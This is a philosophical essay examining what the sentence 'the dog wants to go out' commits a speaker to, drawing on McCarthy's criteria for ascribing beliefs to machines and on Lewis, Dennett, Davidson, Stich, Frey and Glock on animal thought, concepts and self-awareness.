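People can also agree rigorously within a bad theory. Astrologers who share a set of charts may agree that a client would have prospered had he been born an hour later. McCarthy therefore separated questions within a theory from the question of whether to accept it. The ski instructors settle the first kind with a film. Whether to accept a theory depends on how well it fits a large range of events, including many that nobody mentioned in the original argument. We have to judge the theory of wanting and believing the same way when we apply it to dogs, and the fact that dog owners all use it isn't enough to justify it.

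### Judging a whole scheme of beliefs and goals

An approximate theory needs a way to decide which beliefs and wants a particular dog has. McCarthy approached this problem in steps, starting with a machine whose workings somebody fully understands. For such a machine, one can draw up a rule, which he wrote as *B(s, p)*, meaning "when the machine is in state *s*, it believes the sentence *p*". He called this rule a first-order definition. It works for one machine, and whoever draws it up can make it as arbitrary as they like.

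He thought no such rule could cover every machine, so he used his second-order definition to test proposed rules instead. He wrote it as *β(W, M, B)*, meaning that *B* is a good account of what machine *M* believes in world *W*. He considered an account good if it matches our idea of what the machine would believe, even if those beliefs are false.

Now take a proposed scheme for the dog. In one state, when it has just come back from a walk, the scheme ascribes the belief that the back door is shut and no want to go out. In another state, three hours later, it ascribes the same belief and the want. The sentences belong to the person doing the ascribing, and McCarthy did not assume that the system has them inside it. He treated goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if …", so the want becomes "It would be good if I were outside". His criteria for judging such a scheme include these:

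- *Consistency.* The ascribed beliefs should conflict as little as possible. A scheme on which the dog believed the back door both open and shut would have to earn this oddity by explaining something. The scheme should also include the obvious consequences of what it ascribes.
- *Reasonable change.* New beliefs should come from something the system observed, something it was told, or something that follows from its earlier beliefs, and they should not change too fast. The dog may come to believe that the door is open when it hears the latch, but not for no reason at all.
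- *Rational action.* The system should do what it believes will achieve its goals, and the more of its behaviour a scheme explains in this way, the better.
- *Economy.* The scheme should ascribe as few beliefs as will account for what the system does, and they should change as little as possible.

McCarthy also wanted a system's statements to match the beliefs ascribed to it, unless the scheme gave it a reason to lie. He allowed the scheme to include beliefs about the system's own mind where needed. Neither point adds much to the scheme for the dog.

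No single criterion decides whether the dog wants to go out. We might make its actions look more rational by supposing that it changes its mind every few seconds, but that scheme would do badly on the criterion of reasonable change. McCarthy admitted that his criteria were vague, and thought they should stay rather vague even after more work, because people want to ascribe beliefs in a family of different cases. He did not say how to trade one criterion off against another, so a judge who cared most about economy might prefer a different scheme from a judge who cared most about rational action.

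### A language for what people can find out

McCarthy added that the language for stating such a scheme must be able to express what an observer can actually find out about someone's state of mind, not only what she could find out with access to their nervous system or circuit diagram. He called a language that can do this epistemologically adequate.

One of his examples was a cup of hot coffee. A complete physical description would give the position and velocity of every molecule, but a robot with a camera could not record what it had seen in those terms. It would need a way to record that the cup was nearly full and the coffee was hot. A dog's owner is in much the same position. She can find out that the dog has been inside since noon, that it keeps looking at the door, and that petting doesn't satisfy it. "It wants to go out" sums up these findings in a form she can use. She could not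 express them in a language that described only the dog's neurons.

McCarthy used a thought experiment to argue that she would need this language even if she knew all of physics. It is set in Life, a mathematical world devised by John Conway. Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Mathematicians have shown that patterns of cells can work as computers and copy themselves. McCarthy imagined that some of these patterns were intelligent robots that knew this rule, which is all the physics of their world, and the state in which their world had begun.

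Even these robots couldn't calculate what their neighbours were about to do, because they would have to simulate the world from inside it, and the simulation would run more slowly than the world. No cleverer method could predict every pattern, because a robot that had one could predict its own next act and then do something else. McCarthy concluded that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others and expect them to do whatever they believed would achieve their goals.

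He admitted that he had no idea how to prove this. The thought experiment shows that short cuts would still be needed even with complete knowledge of the physics, but it leaves open whether beliefs and purposes are the only short cut that would work. For example, a robot might do well enough by noticing that its neighbours always turn left at a wall.

### Lewis's platitudes

A few years before McCarthy, the philosopher David Lewis also held that mental words get their meanings together, from a theory. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explained the idea with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once his partner in the gold fields, Y set a bomb, and X gave Z a lead pipe. The detective never says who X, Y and Z are, but his listeners know what the names mean, because each stands for whoever played a certain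 part. If they discover that only Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the story, they must conclude that X is Plum.

Lewis treated everyday psychology as a story of the same kind. He proposed collecting all the platitudes about how mental states are connected with each other, with what happens to the senses and with behaviour, counting only those that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. One might be "Someone who wants to leave a room and thinks the door is open tends to go to the door." "Wanting to leave" then means whatever state has the connections that the platitudes describe. If scientists find that a particular neural state has those connections, it follows that this state is the want, without any further decision to identify the two.

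An owner who has never studied dogs could get her expectations from either account, but Lewis and McCarthy differ about what happens if the story fits in more than one way. If the detective's story turned out to fit a second trio besides Plum, Peacock and Mustard, Lewis thought that we would be inclined to call it false and to say that "X" named nobody. McCarthy was more tolerant, and suggested saying that a system believes something in a given state if every reasonably good scheme ascribes that belief to it. If only some of the schemes ascribe a belief, we can drop that belief and keep the rest.

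Lewis's account is more helpful in explaining how a dog could have wants when the platitudes are mostly about people. Some platitudes are false of dogs, since a dog that wants to go out can't say so. But Lewis allowed for stories that are slightly wrong. If the detective gets a time wrong by twenty minutes, his names still stand for the people who come closest to fitting his story, provided they come close enough and nobody else comes equally close. A dog's state might likewise count as wanting if it comes close enough to playing the part that wanting plays in people. Lewis conceded that the idea of nearly fitting a story is hard to analyse, so he did not say how close a dog has to come.

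### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) compared three ways of predicting what something will do. When we take the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. When we take the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on springs or a battery. When we take the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants.

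We can take all three stances towards a dog. A vet who knows how a sedative acts on the brain can predict that the dog will stay on its blanket. An owner who expects the dog to need the garden after drinking a large bowl of water is assuming that its bladder works normally. She is taking the design stance, which Dennett applied to living things as well as artefacts. But to predict whether the dog will go to the front door or the back, she will do best to consider what it has seen and what it wants.

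Under Dennett's rules for doing this, we assume that an agent believes the truths its experience has made available to it, so far as they matter to its interests. If a dog was in the kitchen when someone bolted the back door, we assume it believes the door is shut, but we don't ascribe to it a belief about how many screws the bolt has. We start with basic desires, such as those for food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then add desires for whatever the agent believes will best satisfy them. Dennett thought this worked with most mammals most of the time. People can use it to design better traps by considering what the animal knows and what it wants to avoid.

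Dennett concluded that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great variety from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. McCarthy found Dennett's earlier statement of these ideas very close to his own, but said he put more emphasis on the criteria for ascribing particular qualities to particular machines. The two approaches work well together for someone watching a dog, who can use Dennett's rules to decide which beliefs and wants to ascribe first, and McCarthy's criteria to check the result.

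### Can invented beliefs save any want?

If behaviour depends on wants and beliefs together, someone can defend any claim about a want by inventing beliefs to go with it. Suppose a dog stands at the back door, ignores being petted, runs onto the lawn when someone opens the door, and comes back ten minutes later to sleep. A visitor insists that the dog wanted a biscuit. The visitor says it went to the door because it believed that the family kept biscuits in the porch, ran past the porch because it came to believe that they had moved the biscuits to the lawn, and went to sleep because it now believes that nobody will put any more out until tomorrow. In this story, the dog does what it thinks will get it a biscuit at every step, so the story satisfies the principle of rationality.

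This shows that the principle cannot test a want-ascription by itself. McCarthy also relied on economy. If two schemes account for the behaviour and the changes of state equally well, but one ascribes everything the other does and more, we should prefer the smaller one. We therefore ascribe no beliefs to a stone that does nothing. He also preferred a scheme that fits a family of machines to one that fits a single machine. "Wants to go out" meets this standard well because it applies to millions of dogs at doors, most of which have never had a biscuit in a porch.

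His exact rule doesn't quite refute the visitor, though. It applies only when one scheme contains the other, and the biscuit story doesn't contain the ordinary one, because it replaces the want to go out with a different want. To say that the ordinary story involves fewer beliefs, we would have to count them, and Dennett doubted that anyone could devise an agreed way of doing that. The dog's belief about the porch, for example, could count as one belief or as separate beliefs about biscuits, porches and the family's habits.

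A better reason for rejecting the biscuit story is that nothing happened to give the dog the beliefs in it. The dog didn't see anyone move any biscuits, so the story fails McCarthy's test of reasonable change. Dennett made a similar demand. His rules start from true beliefs, so anyone who ascribes a false one must explain how the agent came to hold it, such as through an illusion, a lapse of memory or a lie. He said the same of bizarre desires. The visitor needs to give three such explanations and hasn't given any.

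We can weigh invented beliefs by their probability instead of counting them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the dog was initially as likely to want a biscuit as to want to go out, but that it has only a one in ten chance of holding each of the three beliefs the visitor ascribes to it, independently of the others. The chance that it holds all three is then one in a thousand. Even if the dog would be certain to stand at the door and ignore the petting under the biscuit story, and would have only a 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, chance of doing so under the ordinary story, the odds would be 480 to 1 in favour of the ordinary story. The visitor can add details to make his story fit the dog's behaviour better, but each one makes the story less likely to begin with.

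Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this about goals. They pointed out that infinitely many goals could explain any behaviour, and that a complicated goal can always be made to fit a path more closely than a simple one. In their third experiment, 23 people watched a dot take one or more indirect routes to a target, then predicted which way it would go from a new starting point. If an obstacle explained the bend in the route, participants expected the dot to go straight to the target next time. If the dot had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same empty square, they came to infer that this was an extra goal and expected the dot to do it again, especially when the detour was long.

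When a model allowed for such extra goals but treated them as less likely from the start, its predictions correlated with people's at 0.96. For the model that let the dot change its goal at any time, the correlation was only 0.54. Because that model could explain every bend as a change of goal, it predicted more arbitrary changes in the future. The visitor's story likewise fits everything the dog has done today, but he can't predict what it will do tomorrow without inventing more beliefs.

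Simplicity is a reason to prefer a story, but the simpler story may still be false. If the family did keep biscuits in the porch until last week, the visitor's first belief is no longer far-fetched, and the owner should take him more seriously.

McCarthy was optimistic that good schemes would rarely disagree much. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, or coded message. A solver can't usually prove that her solution is the only one, but people almost never find two different solutions that both make sense unless the message is very short. He added that if radically different ways of ascribing beliefs were equally good, we would notice hopeless ambiguities in what we say about our acquaintances. But we have watched and talked to our acquaintances for years, while a dog's single scratch at the front door gives us as little to work with as a very short cryptogram. "It wants to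 go out" and "It wants to see who is on the step" explain the scratch about equally well, and neither requires strange beliefs. By McCarthy's rule for rival schemes, the owner can say for now only that the dog wants the door open. If she opens it and the dog runs straight past the postman onto the grass, she can say that it wanted to go out.

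## What the sentence leaves open about the dog's concepts, thoughts and feelings

An owner who says that her dog wants to go out describes its want in words that the dog doesn't have. To her, "out" means beyond the walls of a building, and she knows that a covered market is only partly outdoors and that a garden built inside a film studio isn't outdoors at all. The dog probably knows none of this. If "to go out" attributed her idea of outside to the dog, the sentence would probably be false, and McCarthy would have been wrong to say that using it commits her to no elaborate view of the dog's mind.

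Several philosophers have argued in roughly this way that animals have no beliefs, or none that we can put into words. Their arguments also cast doubt on animals' wants. A want leads to a particular act only in combination with beliefs, and whatever stops us from saying what a dog believes may also stop us from saying what it wants.

### The oak and the oldest tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it paws at the oak's trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought that people watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and that they would almost surely be right.

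Donald Davidson quoted this story in his essay *Rational Animals* to cast doubt on it. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight. Should we say the dog believes that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, or in the tree the cat climbed last time? Davidson found it hard to make sense of such questions, and concluded that we don't seem able to distinguish between quite different things the dog might believe.

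A true statement about what someone wants or believes may become false if we replace one description of a thing with another description of the same thing. Philosophers call this semantic opacity. For example, Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, but he did not want to marry his mother, even though Jocasta was his mother. Statements about what people do usually lack this opacity, since Oedipus did marry his mother without knowing it. Davidson treated opacity as a mark of statements about propositional attitudes, which are states such as belief, desire and intention whose content we give with a sentence. He argued that if we say a dog "believes" or "wants" something but treat the statement as lacking opacity, it is questionable whether we are ascribing such a state to the dog at all.

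The same question arises at the back door if the garden is also the only part of the property that the insurers refuse to cover. Nobody would know how to find out whether the dog wants to go into the garden or into the uninsured part of the property.

But some changes of description do matter to a dog. A dog might bark and back away when its owner comes home in a gorilla costume, then run up to him when he speaks. At first it wants to get away from the figure in the hall but not from its owner, although he is that figure, and we need both descriptions to explain what it does. Even Davidson's question about the tree the cat climbed last time might have an answer. If the dog lost sight of the cat and ran straight to the tree where it had cornered the cat the day before, we would have some reason to say that it expected to find the cat there again. Dogs do not compare the ages of trees, so being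 the oldest tree in sight makes no difference to how this dog treats the oak. That is a reason to avoid the phrase "the oldest tree in sight" when we describe what the dog believes, but not to stop describing its beliefs.

Davidson also argued that to believe something is a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He allowed that there is no fixed list of such beliefs, but he held that a thought's identity depends on its place in a network of beliefs. The same applies to wishes, fears and intentions. Whatever thought we first ascribe to a dog, he said, we soon come to further beliefs that we have no idea how to look for in it, and without them the first ascription looks doubtful.

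In an earlier essay, *Thought and Talk*, Davidson (1975) used a human example for a similar purpose. He asked how sure we are that some of the ancients believed that the earth was flat. Our earth is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star, and he asked whether someone who believes none of this is thinking about the earth. He did not answer, and wanted only to shake the reader's confidence. Most readers will probably still think that the ancients had beliefs about the earth, because the ancients walked on it, ploughed it and buried their dead in it. A dog has similar practical dealings with its garden, since it can find its way there, recognise it when the door opens, and tell it apart from the kitchen. Davidson would need to show why such dealings never determine what a want is about.

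### Bones, imitation bones and imitation gardens

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, made the best case he could for both yes and no. The case for yes starts from everyday psychology, in which wants come from deprivation, beliefs come from perception and inference, and the two together produce behaviour. This theory explains why a man who has seen his wife put beer in the refrigerator goes there when salty crisps make him thirsty. It explains a dog's trips to its dish in the same way. Since people and the higher animals share an ancestry and behave alike in many ways, it would be remarkable if the theory were true of people and false of dogs.

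The case against begins when we try to say what the dog believes. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. We would naturally say he believes there is a meaty bone in the yard. But Fido knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale. He might gnaw a plastic bone coated with flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain to him how it differed from a real one. Stich argued that if a human being were this ignorant about bones, we would refuse to say that he had beliefs about them. We should therefore also refuse to say that Fido has beliefs about bones, or about meat, yards and burying.

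The same argument applies to "to go out". Suppose someone built a large hall with turf, a breeze, hedges and the smell of rabbits. If a dog that had been scratching at the door ran in, sniffed about and settled down contentedly, it would have got what it wanted without going outdoors. A bare concrete yard open to the sky might leave it as restless as before. If so, what the dog wants isn't quite what we mean by going out, even if the two coincide in an ordinary house.

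The Australian philosopher David Armstrong tried to deal with this problem in 1973, in a passage that Stich quotes at length. He thought that when we describe a dog's beliefs, we identify the things the beliefs are about without saying how the dog thinks of them. Suppose we say that the dog believes its master is at the door. On Armstrong's reading, the dog has some idea that picks out the same man as our words "its master", and another that picks out the same object as "the door". It also has an idea of a relation that holds between much the same pairs of things as our word "at". We don't know what these ideas are like, and Armstrong suggested that animal psychologists might need generations to find out.

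This reading answers the puzzle about the oak. If the words only have to pick out the right tree, we don't need to choose between "that oak" and "the oldest tree in sight", because both do so. Davidson considered a reading of this kind and objected that it still implies that the dog can pick out the tree somehow. He then asked what description would suit a dog, and doubted that a dog could think of anything as a tree. But the dog may have ways of picking out the oak that don't require thinking of it as a tree. It can approach that trunk rather than the next one, recognise it by smell, and come back to it tomorrow.

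Stich objected that English lacks a way of speaking as loose as Armstrong needed. We may be able to swap two names for the same thing when reporting a belief, but we can't swap two predicates just because they are true of the same things. Suppose the people who will audit Jones's class happen to be exactly those who have watched a giant panda give birth in captivity. Jones may believe that the head of department will audit his class. It does not follow, on any reading, that he believes the head of department has watched a panda give birth. Stich allowed that Armstrong could avoid this problem by inventing a new verb, "believes*", for which such swaps are valid.

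The difficulty about predicates matters especially for our sentence, because its content clause is nearly all predicate. "To go out" doesn't name the garden or the door. On Armstrong's reading, "go out" would stand for an idea of the dog's that applies to much the same journeys as ours, though the two ideas might differ over a trip to the hall with the turf.

Stich's deeper objection was that research couldn't achieve what Armstrong thought it could. Suppose that years of work gave us a complete list of the shapes, textures, colours and organic molecules that lead Fido to treat something as a bone. We would know exactly which objects fell under his concept, but we still couldn't say that he believes there is a bone in front of him, because his concept covers different things from ours. Nor could we say that he believes there is an object with those geometrical and chemical properties in front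 of him, since only someone who knew geometry and chemistry could believe that. Stich concluded that we are comfortable giving a belief a definite content only when the believer has a broad network of related beliefs much like our own, so our trouble in saying what animals believe doesn't come from ignorance about them.

Davidson thought most of the beliefs in this network must be true. Stich thought they must instead be similar to ours, because someone who held no false beliefs but lacked enough of ours would be just as hard to describe as someone with many false beliefs.

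Stich thought that our concept of belief doesn't settle whether animals have beliefs. He argued that a belief, as we ordinarily understand it, both plays a role in producing behaviour and has a content that we can express. The people we usually talk about have states that meet both conditions, but a dog's states play the role without having a content we can express. If we call the dog's states beliefs anyway, we have to accept beliefs that are, as far as we can tell, neither true nor false, and it becomes unclear what it would be for the dog to reason well. If we refuse because we can't express their content, we also have to deny that a future scientist could have beliefs about a theory utterly unlike anything we know, which is absurd.

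### Our words as a scale

McCarthy answered the objection that dogs lack our concepts by saying that the sentences in his schemes of belief belong to the ascriber, who chooses their language for her own convenience. An English writer could even write down all of a dog's beliefs in French. McCarthy added that we can say a thermostat believes the room is too cold without saying that it understands the concept of "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

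This is a good reply to anyone who moves directly from "the dog has no concept of outside" to "the dog cannot want to go out". But it doesn't explain how a sentence can correctly describe a creature's state if nothing in the creature corresponds to the words. Davidson himself offered an explanation that can help, in a different essay where he compared ascribing beliefs to weighing things.

In the time of William I, a pound weighed as much as 7,680 grains of wheat. We could report the weight of anything by comparing it with other things like this, but it is easier to use numbers, as when we say that the Koh-i-Noor diamond weighs 109 carats. Although the number 109 isn't part of the diamond, we can use it to describe the diamond's weight because the relations between numbers match the relations between weights. For example, if one diamond weighs twice as many carats as another, it also weighs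 twice as many grams.

Davidson suggested that we use sentences in a similar way to keep track of what people think. We can say in English that Sebastian believes that Naples is north of San Francisco, even if Sebastian knows no English. Davidson also mentioned W. V. Quine's view that a cat can believe that food's on without knowing the sentence "Food's on". The things we mention to specify a state of mind don't have to play any part in the mind of the person or animal in that state.

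The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so it makes no sense to ask whether a mineral of hardness 8 is twice as hard as one of hardness 4. We can treat English sentences about dogs in the same way. The difference between "wants to go out" and "wants its dinner" corresponds to a difference in the dog, but the difference between "wants to go into the garden" and "wants to go into the uninsured part of the property" does not. On this view, Davidson's unanswerable questions show that English sentences are a coarse scale when we apply them to dogs, not that there is nothing for them to measure.

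Davidson would not have accepted this use of his comparison. We can use numbers to report weights only because heavy objects stand in the right relations to one another, and he held that a dog's states lack the dense network of logical relations that beliefs need. The comparison therefore answers the objection that the dog can't have our sentence in its head, but we need evidence about dogs to know whether their states have enough structure for even a coarse scale.

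McCarthy (1981) thought that evidence of this kind could be obtained. In *The Minds of Dogs*, he described a house he once had with a glass-walled courtyard in the middle. If he put food outside a closed glass door, neither his dog nor his cat would look across the courtyard and notice that a door on the other side was open, though they sometimes found it by searching. A person in their place would probably think of the courtyard as a single space that she could enter by any of its doors. If a dog does not think of space this way, "to go out" may suggest more than is true of it, and "to go through there" may describe its want better.

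McCarthy also wondered whether a hungry dog thinks of particular foods or has some more general thought of food. He proposed training dogs to ask for specific foods, then sometimes offering a dog a set of dishes after it had asked for one. If it ate what it had asked for, that would be some evidence that it had wanted that food in particular. If it chose afresh each time, "wants its dinner" might be the most precise description we could accurately give. We can investigate how finely to distinguish a given animal's thoughts and wants without deciding whether dogs have beliefs in the fullest sense.

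McCarthy's picture of language makes Stich's problem seem less peculiar to animals. He imagined that each person or machine stores its knowledge in a huge network, where a thought gets its meaning from its links to everything else. A speaker would have to transmit nearly her whole experience to communicate one thought completely, so she translates it into public language, and the translation is always approximate. McCarthy pointed out that we face the same limit when we ascribe thoughts to others, because we can't fit an entire network into one sentence. A botanist and a child who both want to see the bluebells have very different ideas of a bluebell, but we say they want the same thing because the differences don't affect where we should take them. The differences are greater with a dog, but its owner also needs only a translation good enough for her to know what to do.

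Stich might reply that a useful approximation is still not literally true. He also thought that if we revised the concept of belief to suit scientific psychology, content would be one of the first things we dropped. That may be good advice for psychologists, but the person nearest the door cannot follow it, because without the content she would learn from the sentence only that the dog wants something.

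### Does believing require the concept of belief?

Nothing so far shows that an animal without language could have no beliefs at all, and Davidson agreed. He said that his points about trees suggest only that there probably can't be much thought without language. He therefore offered another argument, that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and must have language to have that concept.

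Davidson supported the first step with the example of surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, but I empty the pocket and find none. I might just stop believing that the coin is there. But if I am surprised, he argued, I also notice a contrast between what I believed and what I now believe, and come to think that my earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. He claimed that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of this kind, though not that we think about our own beliefs whenever we believe something.

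For the second step, Davidson argued that having the concept of belief means grasping that a belief may be true or false, and so having the idea of a world independent of what anyone believes. Two people who talk to each other must have this idea, since they can disagree only if they share a world to disagree about. He compared them to surveyors. Someone bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but not its distance. If he can move, he can sight it from two places and work out the distance. In the analogy, the two creatures are the two places, and language is the line between them. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that language is the only way to acquire the idea of an objective world, and said he was offering the analogy in place of an argument.

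Suppose a dog that saw the back door open runs to it and finds it shut. The dog stops, sniffs along the bottom of the door, and goes to look for its owner. Davidson could say that the dog was startled or that it changed its behaviour, but not that it was surprised in his sense. It isn't clear why the dog needs to be surprised in that sense to have beliefs. A creature can replace a false belief with a true one when it encounters the facts, without also thinking that its earlier belief was false. Davidson's claim about a general stock of beliefs is supposed to rule this out, but he gave little support for it beyond the example of the coin.

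Roskies argued in *Davidson on Believers* that the whole argument depends on an ambiguity in "the concept of belief". The phrase could mean the full concept psychologists test for when they ask children what someone else wrongly thinks, only some grasp of an objective reality, or an ability to ascribe mental states that falls between these two. Roskies held that on each reading the evidence from children and animals counts against one of the two steps, and that both steps seem true only if the meaning changes between them. On the full reading, the first step implies that a two-year-old who goes to the cupboard for a biscuit but would fail the psychologists' test has no beliefs, which is hard to believe. On the weaker reading, the first step is more plausible, but it is no longer obvious that a creature needs language to meet the requirement.

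Roskies also noted that Davidson would not deny beliefs to a person who merely stayed silent. We interpret silent people by what they do, and animals do many of the same things. Language could be the best evidence of belief without being the only evidence. Similarly, a rash is evidence of Lyme disease, even though some people with the disease have no rash and many rashes have other causes.

Couto reads Davidson more charitably, as arguing only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. On this reading, Davidson's view would be much closer to McCarthy's refusal to take a position. But the reading is hard to reconcile with *Rational Animals*, where Davidson states his thesis that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language".

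Davidson conceded that we successfully explain and sometimes predict what dogs do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, that we have no general and practical alternative, and that this justifies us in doing it. He denied that it makes the ascriptions true. He said that a person who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might be justified in supposing that one wanted to destroy an aeroplane, but would still be wrong. Davidson knew better because he could explain the missile's movements by the desires of the people who built it. He acknowledged that dogs are different, since their behaviour is far more varied and we often lack a better explanation. An owner who accepted Davidson's view could therefore go on saying "The dog wants to go out" and opening the door, but she would have to regard the sentence as a justified way to explain the dog's behaviour and not as literally true.

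### If there are no desires, are there interests?

Whether the sentence is true matters more when somebody uses it to make a moral claim. In *Interests and Rights* (1980), the philosopher R. G. Frey argued that animals have no interests of the kind that could give them moral rights. On his account, having such an interest means having desires, and desires require beliefs. In his example, a collector wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one. Frey held that to believe this is to believe that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true. He concluded that animals without language have no beliefs, because they can't believe that a sentence is true, and therefore have no desires and no such interests.

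If Frey was right, someone who leaves a scratching dog indoors all day frustrates no desire of the dog's, and the dog has no interest in going out for the person to weigh against their own convenience. Exercise might still be good for the dog, but only in the sense that oil is good for a tractor.

The claim about sentences is the weakest part of this argument. If believing that the door is open meant believing that the sentence "The door is open" is true, then that second belief would mean believing that a longer sentence is true, and so on without end. At some point a person must believe something without believing that a sentence is true. McCarthy's remark about the ascriber's language also applies, because it gives us a use for the sentence that doesn't require the believer to have it. Armstrong's reading helps less, since Frey could say that the dog has no belief for our words to be about.

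Even if animals have no desires, it does not follow that we may treat them as we like. Being in pain may give an animal a claim on us whether or not it has beliefs. Davidson, who denied that dogs have thoughts, wrote in a footnote that he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts or language than to those with them.

### Thinking something and having the thought

Malcolm thought that people go wrong about animals by confusing thinking that something is so with having the thought that it is so. In his view, the dog under the oak thinks that the cat went up the tree, but does not have the thought that it did. A woman running for a bus likewise thinks it is about to leave, or she wouldn't be running. But the words "It's about to leave" need not go through her mind, and if someone later asked what her thoughts had been, she might truthfully say she was thinking about her sister.

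Davidson reports that Malcolm distinguished thinking something from having the thought by levels of awareness. A creature thinks something if it is aware of it, and has the thought if it is aware of being aware of it. In Malcolm's view, only having the thought requires language. Davidson accepted a distinction of this kind, but his own argument led him to deny that a creature could think something without being capable of something like having the thought.

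The distinction may also explain part of a much older dispute. René Descartes denied that animals think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, which follows Malcolm here, he appears to have meant that they lack occurrent thoughts, which someone entertains, brings to mind or is suddenly struck by. A person could agree that animals lack these and still say that the dog thinks its master is at the door.

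McCarthy claims that the speaker doesn't credit the dog with forming "I want to go out" from its parts. Forming a thought this way is similar to having an occurrent thought, but a dog might have an occurrent thought, such as a sudden vivid memory of the garden, without being able to combine those parts. Someone who says that the dog wants to go out leaves open whether the dog has either kind of thought.

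We say, without studying a dog's brain, that some thoughts are beyond it. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that a dog believes its master is at the door, then asked whether it can also believe that its master will come the day after tomorrow, and what it can't do here. One answer is that a dog can show that it expects someone now by pricking up its ears, running to the door and wagging its tail. It is much harder to think of anything it could do on Monday to show that it expects its master on Wednesday rather than on Tuesday or Thursday. A person can say so, write it in a diary, or buy food for Wednesday's dinner.

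The same limit applies to wants. A dog can show in many ways that it wants to go out now, but nothing that dogs ordinarily do would show that one wanted to go out on Thursday. The limit depends on what a creature can do, so it could lie further out than we think. If an animal hid food only on evenings before a morning without breakfast, and did so in a new place the first time it had the chance, we would have some reason to say that it was providing for tomorrow.

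Hans-Johann Glock developed this approach in *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts* (2000). He defended a position between those who deny that animals without language have any thoughts and those who think that animal thoughts differ from ours only in degree. He held that animals can have simple thoughts, because behaviour other than speech can express them. He rejected Davidson's claim that belief requires the concept of belief. But the other objections led him to concede that describing animals in our rich vocabulary is somewhat incongruous, because our words have connections that go beyond anything in the animal's life.

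Glock answers the general claim that thought needs language by pointing to thoughts that do not need it. His view also explains why "The dog wants to go out" sounds sensible while "The dog wants to go out more often this year" sounds like a joke. But it does not remove Stich's difficulty about bones, because a dog's behaviour may express a simple thought perfectly well without showing which English words would express the same thought.

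### Wanting to go out and knowing that one wants to

The dog's want is about the dog itself. If the owner lets another dog out and shuts the door, the first dog keeps scratching. McCarthy wrote goals in the form "It would be good if I were outside", so the dog may seem to need some notion of "I" before it can want to go out.

McCarthy expected there to be many kinds of self-awareness, not a single property that a creature has or lacks. He set out a series of levels for machines, animals and people. The dog examples in the table are not his.

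| Level | What it requires | What it might be in a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some facts that the creature can nearly always observe or control, such as the positions of its joints | It can feel where its paws are and move them |
| 2 | A term for itself as a lasting object that has a place and that other things can't pass through | It judges whether it will fit through the gap in the fence |
| 3 | Regarding itself as one actor among others, able to do things under similar conditions | It sees another dog push the gate open and takes it that it could do the same |
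| 4 | Applying words such as "believes", "wants" and "can" to itself, with beliefs about the past and the ability to imagine future situations | It knows that it wants to go out |

Wanting something doesn't require knowing that one wants it, which belongs to the fourth level. A dog at the first level could have a state that arises when it has been indoors for hours, moves it towards doors, and ends when it is outside. The state would be about this dog because it moves this dog's legs and ends when this dog gets outside. The dog wouldn't need a term for itself to single itself out from other dogs, just as it doesn't need one to swallow its own food. The "I" in "It would be good if I were outside" can therefore belong to the ascriber's language, as "too cold" does with the thermostat.

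The higher levels would still affect what the dog could do. A dog that could judge its own size might give up on a narrow gap without trying it. A dog at the fourth level could take account of its own future wants. It might ask to go out before bedtime because it knew it would want to go out later, when everyone would be asleep. It might also notice that it wanted to go out and wonder whether it wanted to stay by the fire more. An owner who says only "The dog wants to go out" gives her guest no reason to expect any of these abilities.

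McCarthy thought research should determine which animals have a concept of themselves, and he warned against assuming that the answer is a fixed part of an animal's nature. He wrote in 1981 that researchers had discovered that gorillas lack this concept. He then asked what would follow if Penny Patterson, who was teaching the gorilla Koko to sign, found that Koko lacked it too and managed to teach it to her. Koko had presumably wanted things all along. If the lesson succeeded, she would become able to know that she wanted them, but this would not change whether her keepers' earlier remarks about what she wanted were true.

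### What it feels like to want to go out

"The dog wants to go out" doesn't imply that the dog feels restless or uncomfortable, though many people who hear it imagine such a feeling and may be right. McCarthy did not mention feelings in the passage about the dog, and his criteria for ascribing beliefs and goals concern only what a system does, what it has observed and how its states change.

People's wants do not come with any one feeling. Someone who wants to finish a crossword may feel absorbed, irritated or nothing in particular, and a woman can want to be a doctor even while she is in dreamless sleep. Two dogs may both want to go out, one because it has a full bladder and the other because it has heard a fox, and if they feel anything, they presumably feel different things. "The dog wants to go out" can be said of both, so it does not specify what either dog feels.

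She can also coherently say, "The dog wants to go out, though I have no idea what that is like for it." It would be stranger to say, "The dog wants to go out, though it has never felt anything at all." Some philosophers would call this a contradiction, including Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that only creatures with sensation can want things. Others would say it is coherent but very unlikely to be true of a dog. The speaker doesn't need to settle this, because almost everyone who talks about a dog's wants assumes that dogs can feel.

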